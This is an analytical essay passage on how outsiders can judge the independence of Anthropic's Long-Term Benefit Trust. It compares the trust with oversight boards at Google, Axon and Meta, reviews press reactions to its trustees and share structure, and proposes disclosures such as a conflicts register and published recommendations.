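Acceptance is strong evidence that a trust has real power when the candidate would probably have refused a seat without it. A candidate could show this by reading the trust agreement with an independent lawyer before joining and saying so publicly, or by asking for a change to the rules and getting it. They could also name in advance a company decision that would make them resign. When Bernanke joined, he praised Anthropic's "unique governance structure", but Anthropic's announcement did not mention what he had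 examined or asked for, so outsiders can't use any checks he made as evidence.

### Google, Axon and Meta

Google's council on AI ethics lasted nine days, from 26 March to 4 April 2019, and never met. Some employees wanted Kay Coles James of the Heritage Foundation removed because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, gave up his seat within days.

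Google's choice was defensible, since AI affects people of every political opinion and a council whose members all agreed would have had a credibility problem too. But the council had no binding powers and no record, so outsiders had little to judge except its members, and a dispute about one of them was enough to end it.

In 2019 Axon's ethics board advised the company not to put face recognition on its police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers for police use. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and on 2 June Axon announced that it was developing such drones to stop school shootings. Nine members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. Some accounts say the board had eleven members, but the vote implies twelve.

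The resignations damaged Axon's credibility because the members had previously added to it. Outsiders could also understand why they had resigned, since the board had given clear advice weeks earlier and the company had acted against it. If the advice had been secret, Axon could have described the nine resignations as routine turnover.

Meta picked four co-chairs for its Oversight Board, including a former prime minister of Denmark and a former American federal judge. The board announced its first twenty members in May 2020. These names did not satisfy critics, some of whom that September set up a rival group called the Real Facebook Oversight Board.

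The board's decisions probably did more for its credibility than its members' reputations did. Although the company had chosen the first members, the board overruled it in four of its first five decisions, published in January 2021. That May, the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account but told the company that it could not leave the suspension open-ended.

Meta's case also shows that a published trust agreement lets outsiders see the limits of a board's power. In an amendment in the agreement that the Oversight Board (2023) makes public, the company and its platforms state that they intend to follow the board's "individual content decisions". This doesn't cover general policy. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking program. The board later complained that the company had acted hastily and outside its usual procedure, but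 readers of the agreement had no reason to expect that the board could stop the changes.

### Reactions to Anthropic's trustees

Fontaine's appointment in June 2025 shows how one appointment can raise trust in one group and lower it in another. Anthropic announced it in the same week as a set of models for American national security agencies. Officials who worry about foreign spies stealing AI models could welcome a trustee who understood the threat. But *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin when the company's shares began trading, pointed out that one of the four people who elect most of the board runs a leading national security think tank. It argued that the Trust's membership casts doubt on the company's claim to serve humanity.

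A single trustee out of four can't direct the Trust, and Jacobin's complaint would be stronger if it cited a director Fontaine had pushed for or a decision he had influenced. But the complaint does identify a gap, because nobody on the Trust comes from a group that opposes military uses of AI or from a country other than the United States, although the mission mentions all of humanity.

The press interpreted Bernanke's appointment in July 2026 as a signal to outsiders. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called the signal deliberate, because Anthropic relies on its reputation for safety to justify releasing some powerful models and withholding others. In *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, published on a Chinese site for investors, 杨 suggested that Anthropic may have wanted to show that its governance was sound before it sold shares, while it was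 in disputes with the Trump administration and the Pentagon. Neither article shows that Anthropic chose Bernanke to send a signal. The trustees appointed him, and a trustee whose appointment reassures outsiders can also be a good overseer.

### Reactions to the share structure

Reactions to the public filing in October focused more on the Trust's powers than on its trustees. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, described an important limit on the Trust's majority. The Trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and other stockholders elect three more. The Trust also nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote. But nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

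If this is right, the trustees can be sure of only three board seats when they disagree with the founders. They could not replace enough directors to dismiss the chief executive unless a committee that includes his sister, Daniela Amodei, agreed. Her place on the committee matters far more than it would if the committee only suggested names. Outsiders could not have learned of this restriction from the appointments of Bernanke and Stubbs, so they have good reason to give more weight to the governance documents than to who the trustees are.

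Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority". He also wrote in Fortune that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery" (*Berkeley Law professor*, 2026). Other commentators had much the same concern. Stokel-Walker asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) who gets to say no when profit and the mission conflict. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard discussed what would make a safety promise last when it seriously conflicts with profit.

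Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also worried that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble might not know how to ask whether their work benefits the public. This second point is an argument for the current trustees, none of whom made a career in Silicon Valley, even if they lack the technical knowledge that safety researchers want.

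Writers on AI safety were harder to reassure. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. If the company has told investors to expect few sacrifices, trustees who demand a large one will seem to be breaking a promise. But a warning in the filing protects them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company tells investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests and reduce the value of their shares.

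According to UA.News's summary of Fortune's reporting, some critics worried instead that the founders' extra votes and the Trust's powers would together leave public stockholders with little influence over strategy. People can therefore object to the founders' share because they fear weak trustees or because they fear powerless investors, and a stronger Trust would address only the first concern.

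### The missing surveys and market tests

No one appears to have published a survey on whether the trustees make the public, Anthropic's employees or regulators trust the company more. Pollsters often ask people whether they trust AI companies, but few respondents would know that Anthropic has trustees, so these polls can't show how an appointment affected trust.

Market evidence is nearly as scarce. The closest thing to it is PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's scorecard from before the public filing. It gave the company 8.0 for governance, and the analysts expected that score to end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the filing was out, the widest range of any item on the card. They named three unknowns, none of them about who the trustees were: whether the company's conversion was complete, whether the founders would have control, and whether the Trust would keep its status.

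The share price can't yet show how an appointment affects investors' trust, because Stubbs, the newest trustee, joined about a month before public trading began. The shares opened at $111.50, about a third above the offering price, which suggests that the governance structure didn't worry buyers much, but not that they valued it. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that investors had asked little about governance before the offering. Jesse Fried thought the changes had weakened the Trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is governed.

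Mowshowitz used prices from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to estimate that news of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had lowered the company's expected value by about 4%. Researchers could use prices from around 9 July 2026, the day Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, to estimate the effect of that news in the same way, but no one seems to have published such an estimate.

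The fifth trustee's appointment will be the first chance to see how the share price responds to a new trustee. The response will be easy to misread, because a rise might mean that investors think the trustee will prevent a disaster, or that they expect the trustee not to interfere. The price measures investors' confidence, but the Trust exists partly to act against investors' wishes when public safety requires it.

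### Famous trustees

One objection to the recent appointments is that famous trustees lend the company their reputation without adding oversight. The usual example is Theranos, a blood-testing company whose directors included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. They impressed investors and journalists but didn't know enough to discover that the company's technology didn't work. When Shultz's grandson, who worked there, warned him, Shultz at first believed the company.

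Fame can still help with oversight, because a famous trustee has more reputation to lose and can attract more attention to a dispute. If Bernanke resigned over an unsafe model, newspapers around the world would report it that day, and Anthropic's managers know this. A little-known expert might explain their resignation better, but far fewer people would read the explanation.

Both advantages depend on outsiders finding out what happened. Shultz and Kissinger also had reputations to lose, but for years nobody outside Theranos could see how little they had checked. The objection is therefore right about fame alone. It is less convincing about Bernanke, who has also led a committee through a crisis, experience that would be useful even if no one had heard of him. Stubbs's name probably reassured fewer people than Bernanke's did, but he can find a mistake in a safety test.

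### Trustees whom everyone accepts

Another objection is that trustees acceptable to everyone may never act. If the founders, investors, governments and safety researchers can each discourage the appointment of anyone they strongly dislike, the remaining candidates may never have shown that they are willing to make a powerful enemy. The founders will object to people who have fought chief executives, and investors will object to people who have called for a pause in AI development. Governments will be wary of anyone who has leaked secrets or led protests.

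A trustee whom many people can't accept may destroy the trust's board before it does anything. Google cancelled its AI ethics council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, because employees and others objected to some of its members. Trustees would also need employees' support in a dispute. OpenAI's directors lacked that support when they fired Sam Altman in 2023, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

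Widely accepted people can be tough in office. The Senate confirmed Paul Volcker as chair of the Federal Reserve in 1979 with very little opposition. To stop inflation, he then raised interest rates so far that farmers drove their tractors to Washington to protest. But Volcker had a clear task and a four-year term as chair, while Anthropic's trustees have a vague task and need their colleagues to renew them every year. The concern that widely accepted trustees won't be tough is therefore stronger at Anthropic than at a central bank, but longer terms would address it better than choosing more controversial trustees.

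Each of the four groups could also have one trustee it especially trusts and tolerate the others. A safety researcher who had publicly criticized Anthropic would make some investors nervous, but Bernanke's presence could reassure them. This works only if the groups judge the Trust as a whole, and the reaction to James suggests that people don't always do that.

### What the Trust could publish

The Trust should publish its trust agreement first, because the agreement is the best evidence in the example above and would be easy to release. It already exists, and the Trust could remove anything that would help an attacker. Other disclosures would tell outsiders more about the trustees and how they use their powers.

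Published criteria for trustees would help only if some plausible candidate could fail them. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise as the areas the Trust should cover, and the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has named expertise, independence and sound judgment as its standard. Almost everyone the trustees would consider has at least one of these. A more useful rule would reserve one seat for someone who has designed safety tests for advanced AI models. Outsiders would notice if the seat stayed empty or went to someone else. A narrow rule might force the trustees to reject an excellent person, so they should be able to break it if they explain why.

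A conflicts register would list each trustee's outside jobs, paid advice, large investments and gifts to any organization they lead. Members of the British Parliament already publish such a list. A register would show whether Bernanke, for example, still has ties to investment firms. StartupCafe's *Startup-ul AI Anthropic îl aduce pe fostul preşedinte al Rezervei Federale* reports that he worked with Citadel and PIMCO after leaving the Federal Reserve. Those ties may have ended long ago, but if they haven't, and either firm owns Anthropic shares, he could have a client who profits from the company even though he doesn't. Some candidates would dislike the loss of privacy, but most people who have held high public office are used to it.

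The Trust should also give reasons when a trustee leaves. Outsiders still don't know why Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left in January 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move to an executive job at Anthropic is easier to understand, but only because the company announced the job.

Under American securities law, if a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement with the company about how it operates, and an executive knows this, the company must report the resignation within four business days, describe the disagreement, and publish any letter the director wrote about it. This rule now applies to the directors whom Anthropic's trustees elect, but not to the trustees themselves. The Trust could adopt the same rule and let departing trustees publish their own statements. Trustees who leave for private reasons, such as illness, could confirm that they had no disagreement, and a refusal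 to confirm this would suggest to outsiders that there was one.

A public record of the trustees' advice would be the most informative disclosure and the hardest to get right. Without one, outsiders can't tell trustees who often persuade the company from trustees who never object. But the advice may include commercial secrets or details of how to misuse a model. Managers might also stop asking for advice that could embarrass them later, and trustees might start giving advice meant to look good in print.

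In 1993 the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings after five years. The economist Ellen Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage found in a 2008 study that members then became less willing to voice disagreement during the discussions. Publishing what trustees say to one another could have the same effect, so the Trust should keep its discussions private and publish only its formal recommendations.

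Each year the trust could report how many formal recommendations it had made, on what subjects, and how many the company had followed. It could publish the full recommendations two or three years later, with dangerous details removed. But if the board rejected a recommendation to delay a model for safety reasons, the trustees should be able to say so at once, because a report two years after the release would be too late to help.

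A decorative trust could manipulate even this record by recommending only what the company already planned to do, so a trust whose advice is always followed may have asked for nothing difficult. Outsiders would learn more from the recommendations the company resisted and from what the trustees did next.

Gadinis expects companies to disclose more once they are public, both because the law requires it and because they want investors to trust them. That will probably reveal more about Anthropic's finances and safety work, but it is less likely to reveal much about the trustees if investors keep asking so little about governance. The trustees could ask the company to agree to these disclosures now, without waiting for investors to ask, and a refusal would be worth publishing.
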